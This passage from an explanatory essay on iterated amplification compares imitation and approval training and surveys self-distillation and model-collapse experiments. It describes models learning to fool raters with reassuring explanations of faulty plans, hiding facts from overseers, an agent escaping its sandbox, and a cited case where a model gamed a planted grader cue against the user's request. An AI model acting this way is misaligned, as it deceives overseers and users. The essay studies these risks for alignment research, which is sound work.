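- Imitation: M(n+1) answers Q with what a human consulting Mn would write.
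- Approval: M(n+1) answers Q with the X that makes r(Q, X, Mn) as large as possible.

Unrolling M3 gives a tree in which humans and models alternate. M3 is at the top, above a human who rates its answers. She consults M2, which maximizes the approval of a human who consults M1, and M1 maximizes the approval of a human who in effect has no help. In imitative amplification, we could replace each model with a human who writes the same answer, but here the human only rates the answer and might never have written it herself. As Hubinger points out, analysing this tree means analysing many models, each trained to maximize the approval of a different part of the tree.

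Training can still converge to a single limit. The earlier induction also works for ratings if every chain of subquestions ends and the model breaks ties in a fixed way. But it is harder to ensure that every chain ends, because a rater has to finish judging every answer the model might propose, including a text designed to keep her asking for more information, while the human in imitative amplification only has to finish answering the question.

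Christiano defined this limit, max-HCHᴬ, in 2016, in the same post as HCHᴾ. For a reinforcement learning algorithm A, max-HCHᴬ is the answer A gives when it seeks the highest possible rating from a human who can herself consult max-HCHᴬ. If A is a perfect maximizer, max-HCHᴬ is a fixed point of approval-based amplification. His intuition was that max-HCHᴬ, unlike HCHᴾ, could probably be as capable as the algorithm behind it.

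Hubinger says that approval-based amplification doesn't find the answer HCH would most approve of. To find that answer, we would maximize approval only once, at the top, using a rater whose assistants are all human. In approval-based amplification, the rater's assistants are models that were also trained to win approval, and this can change her rating.

### Three plans for a leaking network

Suppose a water company asks how to reduce leaks, and there are only three possible plans. A human rates each plan out of ten, once with HCH's help and once with help from a model trained for approval.

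| Plan | What it achieves | Chance that the assisted human writes it | Rating with HCH's help | Rating with an approval-trained model's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: repair the oldest pipes first | A modest saving | 98.9% | 6 | 6 |
| B: vary the night-time pressure in a pattern that engineers rarely consider | A large saving | 1% | 8 | 8 |
| C: follow a polished plan based on a faulty calculation | No saving | 0.1% | 2 | 9 |

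A model trained by imitation almost always proposes plan A. HCH would most approve of plan B. A model trained for approval proposes plan C.

Plan C's two ratings differ because the rater can't check the calculation herself, so her rating depends on the answer she gets when she asks whether it is sound. In HCH, other humans work through the calculation and find the error, whereas an approval-trained model gives the reply that its own rater liked best. In the first round, that rater was a human working alone, and she preferred a clear explanation of why the calculation was sound to a complicated account of the error that she couldn't follow, so M1 learned to reassure her. In the second round, M1's reassurance led the rater to give plan C a 9, so M2 learned to propose it.

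If the first human were stricter and gave high ratings only to explanations she could check line by line, M1 would learn to report the error. Plan C would then score 2, and M2 would instead propose plan B, which the imitating model hardly ever suggests.

Hubinger takes seriously the possibility that people are much better at recognizing good ideas than at producing them, in which case training for approval could give access to ideas that no human would have had. Hubinger also takes seriously the possibility that models might learn to produce ideas that sound convincing but are bad. Developers will notice if a bad plan fails within a week, but if it takes ten years to fail, training for approval may look like the better method until then.

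### Rating closeness to a written answer

Approval can lead back to HCH if the human rates how close the model's answer is to her own. She first writes her answer with the current model's help, then reads and rates the new model's answer. Only a matching answer gets the highest rating, so a perfect model has to give the answer she wrote, and we can again replace each model with a human.

Hubinger mentions this exception but doubts that it would work, because reading the model's answer could change how the human thinks about the rating. Suppose the human wrote plan A, and the model proposes plan C with a note explaining that her plan really amounts to C once she counts the costs. If the note persuades her, she may give C the highest rating. Training would then favour answers that change her idea of what counts as close.

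An automated measure of distance would leave no human to persuade, but it would have to detect which differences matter, such as a missing "not" in instructions for a chemical plant. Hubinger thinks a powerful language model could compute such a distance well enough to give a useful training signal.

### Saunders's claim that the two forms are equivalent

William Saunders (writing as William_S, 2019) claimed in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* that, with unlimited computation, imitation and reinforcement learning lead amplification to perform tasks in much the same way. In his version of imitation, the model proposes an answer, and the procedure samples others from the set of possible answers. The amplified system rates each one, and the model learns to output the one rated highest.

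His reinforcement learning version uses a standard method called REINFORCE. The model samples an answer X, the amplified system rates it, and training changes the model's parameters in the direction

rating of X × ∇ log p(X)

Here p(X) is the probability that the model gives X, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. Over many samples, highly rated answers become more likely than poorly rated ones. Saunders says that with perfect distillation and unlimited computation, both versions end up giving the answer the amplified system rates most highly.

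Wei Dai objected that an imitator should give the answer the amplified system would give. For safety, the humans in that system might search only a few candidates, and a faithful copy should reproduce the result of that limited search. Shah agreed and said that both of Saunders's procedures sounded like reinforcement learning. To imitate the amplified system, he would collect its answers to many questions and train the model on them. Hubinger later also classified both procedures as approval-based.

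Saunders replied that he was imagining a human who may do anything she wants, including searching through all possible answers for the one she would rate highest. Imitation allows this by default, and he thought it might be hard to restrict her search without making the system less capable.

His claim therefore holds for a human who always rates every possible plan and writes down the one she rates highest, because copying her answer and maximizing her rating then lead to the same plan. They lead to different plans if she compares only a few before writing plan A.

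If some answers exploit flaws in the rater's judgment, a larger search is more likely to find one. Suppose one in a million possible answers does this. A human who compares 100 random candidates has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing such an answer. Training that samples ten million random answers to the same question will almost certainly include one, and the high rating that answer receives will make the model more likely to repeat it.

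Dai worried about this kind of failure in long training runs. Saunders agreed it was a problem but thought it affected both forms of amplification. He hoped the amplified system could spend more computing power on each new sample, or reject many good answers to avoid accepting a bad one. He said both ideas still needed to be worked out and demonstrated.

In another discussion with Dai, Christiano suggested keeping the model close to an earlier attempt at imitation to make the rater harder to exploit during training. But he thought developers would have to fix the rater's flaws anyway, because a competitive system must be able to search for highly rated actions when people use it, and amplification also strengthens any searching the humans do.

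Dai replied that a search by the overseer would probably be safer than a search by the training process. The overseer knows the situation, so she can decide how many candidates to test and how to avoid generating one that triggers a flaw. With reinforcement learning, the developers have to choose precautions in advance and apply them to every situation. Christiano may be right that some searches are unavoidable, but imitation lets the human decide when and how far to search.

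### The limits of other methods

Many other training methods fit into the amplification framework or borrow from it. Here are their limits when training works perfectly.

| Method | What training does | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive reward modelling | Learns a reward from an assisted human's feedback, then trains the next model to maximize it | A tree of humans and reward-maximizing models, whose behaviour nobody knows |
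| Debate | Trains two copies of a model to win arguments before a human judge | Optimal play, which nobody knows how to describe |
| Reward inference | Infers what the assisted human is trying to achieve, then trains a model to achieve it | Generally not HCH, though the method can be a way to imitate |
| Imitation with an added reward | Trains the model to match the assisted human and to help her earn a reward | HCH if the reward's weight falls to zero, otherwise dependent on the balance |
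| Amplification alongside reinforcement learning | Trains a question-answering model that also helps a human to predict a separate agent | HCH, if HCH can predict the agent and its environment and the imitation loss remains |
| Imitative generalization | Searches for notes that help humans to explain data, then copies humans who use the notes | The judgment of humans who have the best notes |
| HCH imitator as rater | Copies HCH first, then trains a second model to win the copy's approval | The answer that HCH would most approve of |
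| HCH imitator as debate judge | Copies HCH first, then trains models to win debates before the copy | Optimal play before HCH, also unknown |

*Recursive reward modelling.* *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes learning a reward function from a user's feedback. In the recursive version, earlier agents help the user give this feedback. Hubinger unrolls the method into a tree like the one for approval, but he says we don't know what even one instance of reward modelling converges to. The outcome depends partly on the quality of the user's feedback and on whether the agent can trick the user.

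The learned reward can also cover a whole sequence of actions instead of a single answer. This could teach models long-term strategies that short-term approval wouldn't reinforce. But models that optimize for the final output might compete for control of the tree, making it less safe and less capable.

In debate, the first debater chooses which position to defend, so in the limit it chooses the one most likely to win. This gives honest answers only if honesty is the best way to win. Hubinger isn't convinced that it always is, since a false claim can be easier to defend if it has fewer points to attack.

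Hubinger cites a proof by Beth Barnes and Christiano for debates in which each side can question earlier versions of the other. It shows that sufficiently strong debaters can convince a judge with modest computing time of the answer to any problem in NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. Approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling are known to reach NP, a smaller class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. But real models are never arbitrarily strong, so he thinks this difference may matter little in practice.

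*Reward inference.* Hubinger says that HCH is no longer the optimum if developers infer a reward and then train a model to maximize it. In comments on Saunders's post, Christiano calls this a possible way to imitate someone and says he normally has this kind of algorithm in mind when he discusses imitation learning. Their descriptions are compatible, because the limit depends on what the inferred reward includes. Suppose a human sometimes gets 8 when she adds 7 and 2. If the reward covers everything about her behaviour, the model also sometimes gets 8. If the reward covers only her aim of finding the correct total, the model always gets 9.

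*Imitation with an added reward.* Developers can combine the two signals by rewarding highly rated answers and penalizing departures from what the assisted human would write. One common version chooses the model's probabilities to maximize

expected rating − β × D(model‖human)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β is the strength of the penalty. The best model gives each answer X a probability proportional to

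p(X) × e^(r(X) ÷ β)

where p(X) is now the chance that the human writes X, and r(X) is its rating. For the three plans, with the ratings from the table's last column held fixed, the results are:

| Penalty β | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| So large that ratings have no effect | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 28% | 21% |
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 15% | 84% |

With β = 0.5, the model proposes the good plan more than a quarter of the time, but also the faulty one about a fifth of the time. In a full amplification process, the ratings could also shift, because each rater consults an earlier model trained under the same rule. Hubinger describes a similar method that limits how far a model may move from HCH. He says its safety depends on how developers measure that distance and on whether small departures from HCH are harmless.

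In amplification alongside reinforcement learning, developers train an ordinary reinforcement learning agent and a separate question-answering model, then discard the agent. Hubinger warns that before it is discarded, the agent might choose its actions to influence the other model's training, or escape its sandbox and cause harm directly.

*Imitative generalization.* Beth Barnes explains this method in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, which draws on her work with Christiano. Suppose every husky in the labelled photographs is standing on snow, but some in the new photographs are on grass. A network could learn that a husky is a fluffy dog resembling a wolf, or that a husky is any dog in a picture whose bottom half is mostly white. Both rules fit the labelled photographs perfectly. The method searches for notes, z, that maximize

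log prior(z) + sum of log P(y | x, z)

The prior is how plausible humans find the notes z. P(y | x, z) is the probability that a human using the notes assigns to the correct label y for photograph x. Humans find the rule about wolves more plausible, so the notes containing it are chosen. Humans then use those notes to label the new photographs, and a model learns to copy their labels.

The notes can contain knowledge that the humans never had and that ordinary HCH has no way to learn. But text notes might be too long for anyone to use, so Barnes suggests using amplification or debate to help people read them. The notes could instead be an annotated neural network, but its annotations might mislabel a snow detector as a husky detector. The search could also favour notes that merely seem plausible, a risk like the one in maximizing approval. She considers the method a research proposal, not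 yet an algorithm.

*An HCH imitator as rater.* If the imitator were perfect, this method would choose plan B for the leaking network. A real imitator would sometimes approve answers that HCH would reject. A second model trained to maximize the imitator's ratings would tend to produce those answers, so a small average error in the first stage could become a frequent error in the second.

### Why Christiano and Ought moved towards approval

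*Against mimicry*, an Arbital page from Christiano's blog on AI control, explains why Christiano came to doubt direct imitation. A model that can't copy its user exactly lacks the guarantee that Yudkowsky saw in perfect imitation, and its best imitation may be useless.

Christiano imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of attempts, taking about three seconds, and knocks the pile over in the rest. The robot can stack the blocks only if it takes ten seconds, but it can knock them over just as the person does. By many natural measures, its best imitation is to fail every time:

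| Robot's behaviour | Chance of matching the person | D(robot‖person) |
|---|---|---|
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | Infinite |
| Always knocks the pile over | 5% | 3.0 nats |

The developers want the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but the person never stacks them that way. Someone rating the attempts could prefer a slow success to a failure.

In a discussion of the essay, a reader suggested measuring distance so that a slow success counts as close to a fast one, but acknowledged that this might not work where no good measure exists, as with written answers to questions. Christiano said his main concern was imitating an amplified agent, whose answers will eventually exceed what the model can compute. In the essay, he falls back on having the model maximize an inferred reward or a rater's score for how well it reproduces the intended behaviour. He called this sensible, but he also wanted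 to see whether direct imitation could be fixed.

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a similar change in its experiments with people. Until March 2019, Ought studied factored generation, in which participants split up a question to answer it. It then switched to factored evaluation, in which they split up the work of judging answers. For example, Ought would ask whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer, instead of asking for all the nouns in a sentence.

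Ought gave four reasons for the switch:

- If experts or trained models can already produce good answers, people don't need to reproduce that ability by splitting up the task.
- Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku.
- Producing answers to interesting questions required extremely large trees. Experts could fill in whole branches, leaving participants to examine only the difficult ones.
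- A model that can't copy an answer exactly needs to know which of its possible answers are better, and a demonstration doesn't supply this.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what the writer of an album review thought of the music, but could read at most 650 characters, which was always less than the whole review. Two experts, one honest and one trying to mislead the judge, had read the whole review and proposed different answers. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and each pair of replies went to another judge with the same limits. According to the Alignment Newsletter, the malicious expert was given advantages over the honest one because human players might not find the most deceptive strategies.

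These experiments were easier to run but still hard to finish. In one extreme case, 22 participants completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months, and the judge at the top had no answer. Ought responded by having the experts explore only one branch of each tree. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably.

Ought found that participants could identify some invalid arguments by spotting implausible steps. But they often disagreed about which steps were valid, so the method was unreliable even for arguments of one to five steps. This is a concern for approval-based amplification, which uses ratings as its training signal.

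### What approval costs

Hubinger mainly objects that we can't analyse the limit of approval-based amplification as a group of humans, so it is hard to show that its loss is outer aligned at optimum. According to Wei Dai's account of an email conversation, Saunders, and presumably Christiano, thought it could be. Dai didn't understand why, and Saunders said he still owed a fuller argument.

Hubinger points out that training a model for approval directly rewards it for fooling the human overseer into approving of it. The model might hide facts from her or make its internal workings harder to read. He also sees a possible benefit, because a model trained to give useful information could make the assisted human a better overseer. Training for approval of a single answer is also compatible with his requirement that a model be myopic.

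A model may follow what it believes a grader wants even when the user has clearly asked for something else. In an example from OpenAI, the user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained what looked like stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. This model wasn't trained by approval-based amplification, and OpenAI warns that such tests can't reliably measure how common the behaviour is, because models may be suspicious of claims in their prompts.

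Knowing that HCH is the limit of imitation is most useful when the model can copy its target closely. Once the assisted human can do things the model can't, the best available copy may resemble the robot that always knocks over the blocks, and knowing the limit gives little reassurance. Training for approval avoids that problem, but it becomes riskier as models get better at finding answers that fool the rater.

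In the email conversation, Saunders leaned towards using imitation where possible, but recognized that some tasks might be much easier with approval. For example, developers could train the model to copy how the human divides up a plan for the water network, and use approval only to train it to find pressure patterns that engineers can test.

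## Experiments that repeat amplification and distillation

In the first experiments on iterated amplification, in 2018, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human with a short program. They chose tasks with computable answers, so they could measure the trained model's error. Later researchers have repeated similar loops with language models on harder questions, also without a human taking part.

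### Five tasks with known answers

The 2018 system ran four processes at the same time:

1. H, the program, answered questions with the current model's help, and the system recorded H's subquestions and final answers.
2. A second model, H′, learned from these records to make the same choices as H.
3. H′ took H's place and answered many more questions with the current model's help.
4. The main model, M, learned to predict those answers from the questions alone.

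H′ reduces the resources needed for training because it learns only how to split a question and combine the replies, which is easier than learning the whole task. But it adds a second source of copying error. If H′ splits a question badly, M copies the resulting answer even when H would have done better.

| Task | How H splits the question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Find where up to 63 identical shuffles send a card | Does half of the shuffles, then the other half | 7,000 |
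| Find a variable's value from 64 linked definitions | Asks for the two variables it depends on | 6,000 |
| Find the label of the group that contains a given point | Asks for a point nearer to the label, then for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Find the shortest route through a network | Asks for the first step, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Add up a function over all strings that fit a pattern | Fills one blank with 0 and with 1, then adds the totals | 10,000 |

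H could also look up single facts, such as where one shuffle sends a card, and always received the correct reply. Training began with small problems and moved to larger ones whenever M predicted at least 85% of its training answers.

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained a model directly on the correct answers. The model trained by amplification learned all five tasks. It needed at worst modestly more training steps than the direct model, and about twice the computation per question. Direct training required tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification required at most 24,000 calls to H.

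In three of the tasks (the shuffles, the variables and the patterns), every chain of subquestions ends and H makes no mistakes. HCH, with H as the human, therefore gives the correct answer, and any error by M is a departure from HCH. The two network tasks include questions that lead back to themselves, so their correct answers don't come from a finite tree, though they can still be used to check whether M succeeded.

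The shuffles also show how errors move up the tree. H can answer a question about two or three shuffles without help, while a question about 32 to 63 shuffles has depth 4 and needs a tree of 31 copies of H. M was always less accurate than the amplified system it was copying. The amplified system was slightly less accurate than M was on questions one level down, because it needed several correct replies from M. The earlier error calculation predicts this pattern, and here the errors stayed small enough for M to keep learning harder questions.

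So repeated training can come close to HCH without anyone supplying the final answers, at least when a program splits the questions perfectly. We can learn little from the experiments about errors off the training distribution, because the researchers chose the training questions so that every subquestion would come up reasonably often. The experiments also don't test whether people can split real questions well.

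As an example of a real question, Christiano and colleagues use the choice between two designs for a public transport system. A human could ask about cost, usefulness and risk, but she would still have to weigh one group's longer journeys against another group's lower fares. No program can compute the correct answer. The city could build one design and watch what happens, but each data point would take about ten years. Even then, the result would only show how well that design worked. Someone would have to run the tree to learn directly what HCH would have recommended.

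### Language models that copy their own slower answers

A language model often answers better if it revises its work, discusses it with other copies of itself or receives extra information. Researchers have trained models to give these improved answers directly, and mostly test them on questions with known answers, such as competition mathematics. These tests measure accuracy, which can rise even when the trained model poorly imitates the slower process that produced the improved answers.

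*Beyond Self-Consistency* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method close to imitative amplification and cites the 2018 experiments as an earlier example of the same kind of loop. The original model reads the current model's answer and solves the problem again. The current model then learns to imitate the original model's predictions, so that its first attempt improves. In effect, the original model takes the human's role, and the current model is its only assistant and always attempts the whole problem.

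With one assistant, the limit is a chain instead of a tree. The problem never gets smaller, so the induction that works for finite trees doesn't apply. Wu and colleagues prove that, if copying is exact, the first attempt after n rounds matches at least attempt n + 1 in the original model's series of revisions. Training therefore moves towards what the original model would produce if it kept revising forever. Wu and colleagues' full method also trains the model to revise better.

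They also estimate how accurate that limit would be. Let f be the chance that a revision corrects a wrong answer, and b the chance that it spoils a right one. Accuracy stops changing when the two effects balance, which happens at

f ÷ (f + b)

For the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, f was about 3.8% and b about 2.0% on two mathematics competitions, and the estimated limit averaged 65.4%. After 100 training updates, the share of problems the model got right on its first attempt had risen from 53.8% to 59.6%, about half of the way to the limit. Exact copying would have taken it further, but each update changes the weights only slightly.

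The results below average five competitions. For each model, they compare a first attempt with the answer after ten revisions.

| Model's parameters | Original, first attempt | Original, ten revisions | Trained, first attempt | Trained, ten revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 34.8% | 39.7% | 42.0% | 50.5% |
| 4 billion | 55.8% | 64.3% | 61.9% | 69.6% |
| 8 billion | 60.1% | 66.3% | 64.2% | 72.2% |

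After training, the smallest model's first attempts were more accurate than the original model's tenth revisions. The two larger models gained about 72% and 66% of what the original model had gained by revising. All three trained models could still improve their answers, so they had not reached a fixed point.

Updating the assistant helped. In one comparison, the 4-billion-parameter model learned from answers by either the original model or the current one, and was tested on the 2026 AIME competition. First-attempt accuracy was 70.8% with the original model's answers and 72.5% with the current model's. The gap widened after ten revisions, when accuracy was 74.4% and 83.3% respectively.

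The main experiments used the same competition problems for training and testing, but training did not use the answers. Training on AIME 2026 raised accuracy by 7.5 points on that competition and by an average of 2.4 points on three others. Training on the HMMT competition raised accuracy by 4.0 points on HMMT and 3.1 points on other competitions. Some of the improvement therefore carried over to new problems, though these also came from mathematics competitions.

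On six AIME problems, the original model's most common answer was wrong. Training on revisions raised the share of correct answers to these problems from 5.7% to 12.8%. Four of the five rival methods, which mostly train models on answers that many samples agree on, lowered that share. Revision can correct some shared mistakes that a vote would reinforce, though the trained model still got most of these answers wrong.

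### How long the gains last

*Spatial-OPSD* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) amplifies a model by giving it more information instead of assistants. The teacher receives facts about depth, distance and camera position from other software, while the student starts from the same weights but sees only the image and the question. The student learns to match the teacher's predictions, then becomes both teacher and student for the next round. This resembles Shah's example of giving a human more facts, so the limit would not be a tree.

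In *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025), three copies of a model answer a problem, read summaries of one another's answers and try again. They then vote, and each copy trains on those of its own answers that match the vote. Training each copy on its own answers keeps the group varied. Separate models learn to criticize and correct the first attempts.

*Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) applies repeated distillation to a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters. *ImProver 2* (2026) trains a model to rewrite formal mathematical proofs, but the training uses preferences between the model's outputs, so it doesn't test pure imitation.

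| Experiment | Training signal | Scores | Did the gains last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, mathematics | Imitation | 53.8% at the start, 59.6% after 100 updates | They continued through training |
| Liu and colleagues, spatial questions | Imitation | 35.1%, then 44.8%, 47.5% and 47.6% after rounds 1 to 3 | Round 3 added only 0.2 points |
| *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, mathematics | Imitation | 21.4%, then 25.9%, 42.6%, 66.4% and 65.2% at steps 10, 20, 30 and 50 | They reversed slightly after step 30 |
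| Subramaniam and colleagues, group using Phi-3, mathematics | Imitation of answers chosen by vote | 58.8% after round 1, 66.0% after round 5 | Later rounds added about 1.8 points each |
| The same experiment with the Mistral model | Imitation of answers chosen by vote | 22.5% after round 1, 28.2% after round 5 | Later rounds added about 1.4 points each |
| *ImProver 2*, proof rewriting | Preferences | Best after round 2 or 3, depending on the measure | They stopped or reversed |

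Liu and colleagues also tested how often to replace the teacher. When they kept the same teacher throughout, accuracy fell from 44.8% after the first round to 43.2% after the third. When they replaced the teacher after every training step, accuracy fell to zero. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the assistant's answers could change throughout training, but the original model that revised them stayed fixed. The experiments differ too much to isolate the cause of their different results, but a fixed person in imitative amplification might provide similar stability.

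The 14-billion-parameter model's answers also grew longer as it improved, from an average of about 3,500 tokens to 15,900 at step 30 and 20,100 at step 50. This made the model slower, whereas distillation is supposed to replace a slow system with a fast one.

The scores for Subramaniam and colleagues describe the whole group, including its discussion and vote. When they trained a single model instead, its performance peaked after one round and then fell, and its answers became less varied. They also tested a trained model answering alone after one round, which shows how much of the group's advantage a fast model can keep:

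| Model | One copy before training | Debate before training | One trained copy, no debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8% | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| Phi-3 | 45.6% | 53.4% | 50.2% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 18.2% | 17.2% |
| LLaMA-3 | 46.8% | 51.6% | 48.8% |

Of the four models, only Phi-3 kept more than half of the improvement from debate. Most of these scores have a standard error of about two points, so small differences between them are weak evidence.

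A trained model can sometimes outperform the slower process it learned from. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) trains a model on solutions that pass its own checks. In most settings, the trained model was more reliable with a single answer than the original model was when it used the same checks at test time. But imitative amplification also needs the trained model to give the same answers as the slower process.

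Other results also suggest that repetition isn't enough. *ReSAIL* (2026) found that two existing methods of repeated self-distillation did not reliably keep improving a Qwen3 agent on household tasks in a text-based game. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewarded a model for agreeing with its own majority answer. The trained model's majority vote was only somewhat better than the original model's. That experiment optimized a reward, so it is more relevant to approval-based amplification than to imitative amplification.

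### Deeper trees while the model runs

Developers could skip distillation and let a model call copies of itself whenever it answers a question. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) does this for texts too long for a model to read at once. The model writes code to examine parts of the text and can send those parts to further model calls. The researchers also trained a small model to do this, but they trained it on a larger model's records, so the experiment doesn't test self-distillation.

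*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) reproduced the method with two other language models. One level of recursive calls improved accuracy on complex reasoning tasks, but two levels reduced it. On simple searches, even one level reduced accuracy. In one comparison, recursion increased the running time from 3.6 seconds to 344.5 seconds.

Imitative amplification avoids some of this problem because each round adds only one level of calls. It still relies on the human's ability to combine the replies. If an extra level makes the amplified answer worse, the next model will learn the worse answer.

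*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies a training loop to open-ended research, where no answer key exists. One model designs ways for several agents to work together, runs them and grades the results. It is then trained to imitate the records of this work. The improved model grades the next round, so a mistake in its judgment can affect both the training data and the measured progress.

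### When models train on their own output

These loops add revision, discussion or outside information before each round of copying. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) left that step out in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave models traits such as sycophancy, superstition or hostility towards people, then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. In the main imitation experiments, every new model started from the original weights, so only the generated text could pass on the trait.

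Most traits stayed the same or faded. With enough examples, one trait lasted for at least 20 rounds without growing. This resembles the earlier case of a human who repeats the model's reply, where copying preserves a mistake without making it worse.

The exceptions depended on small details. A superstition about luck grew when the first model was trained on 24 examples, but almost disappeared by the sixth round when the first model was trained on 26. In another set of experiments, where models learned from free-form documents, a trait grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth usually made the text less coherent, and one model ended up writing mostly lucky emojis.

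By contrast, traits grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme, when Roe and colleagues trained models to prefer their predecessor's answers to the original model's and carried the weights forward each round. The growth mostly vanished when each round restarted from the original weights. These experiments suggest that preference training can strengthen an unwanted trait more easily than imitation can, but that carrying the weights forward also matters.

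Repeated copying can also lose information. Researchers call severe degradation of this kind model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) identifies three causes: too few samples, a network that can't represent its target, and imperfect training. Suppose a model gives an important warning in one answer out of 1,000, and the developers sample 500 answers to train its successor. There is a 61% chance that none of the 500 contains the warning. If none does, later models have no example to learn it from.

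*Context Collapse* (2026) describes experiments in which rare events disappeared from models' output, and a theoretical result that even 0.1% synthetic data could stop further improvement. It also cites the objection that many predictions of catastrophic collapse assume unrealistic training conditions. Definitions of collapse also differ, and *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses the term when a model does much worse than it would with the same amount of naturally generated data. That comparison can't be made for questions that no person can answer alone.

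Fresh human data can keep information from disappearing. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) reports that keeping human data in every round helps, as does adding generated data to the old data instead of replacing it. It is less clear how much human data a model needs. According to *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), small fixed shares of human data aren't enough, and the effective amount required is greater than earlier work implied.

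Another option is to check the generated answers. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified selection of generated data worked much better than unverified data, and sometimes better than the full human-written dataset. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), a model was trained on answers that a program had checked exactly. It improved with each round, but the gains did not accelerate, and the original model overtook it when both could make enough attempts. Training made good answers easier to obtain but did not extend the range of problems the model could solve.

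Imitative amplification includes fresh human work, because a person answers the smallest questions alone in every round. Her work gives less protection on larger questions if she combines replies she can't check. Replacing her with a model such as H′ further reduces fresh human data.

### Comparing a model with a tree of people

None of these experiments compares a trained model with a tree of humans. In place of humans, the 2018 experiments used a program and the later loops used language models. Ought used people in its experiments with album reviews, but did not train a model to reproduce the tree's answers.

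Researchers could run a small comparison between a model and trees of people. A tree of depth 2 in which each person asks three subquestions needs 13 people. Researchers would need a second tree for each question to measure how often two groups of people disagree, because a difference between the model and one tree might be ordinary human variation. For 100 questions, this would take 2,600 assignments, or 650 hours at fifteen minutes each, plus the work of training the model.

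Even if people always agreed and the model matched them on all 100 questions, its true error rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The test would also only approximate HCH, because HCH consists of copies of one person. But it would measure how closely a trained model matches a tree of people on open questions, which accuracy on mathematics problems measures poorly.
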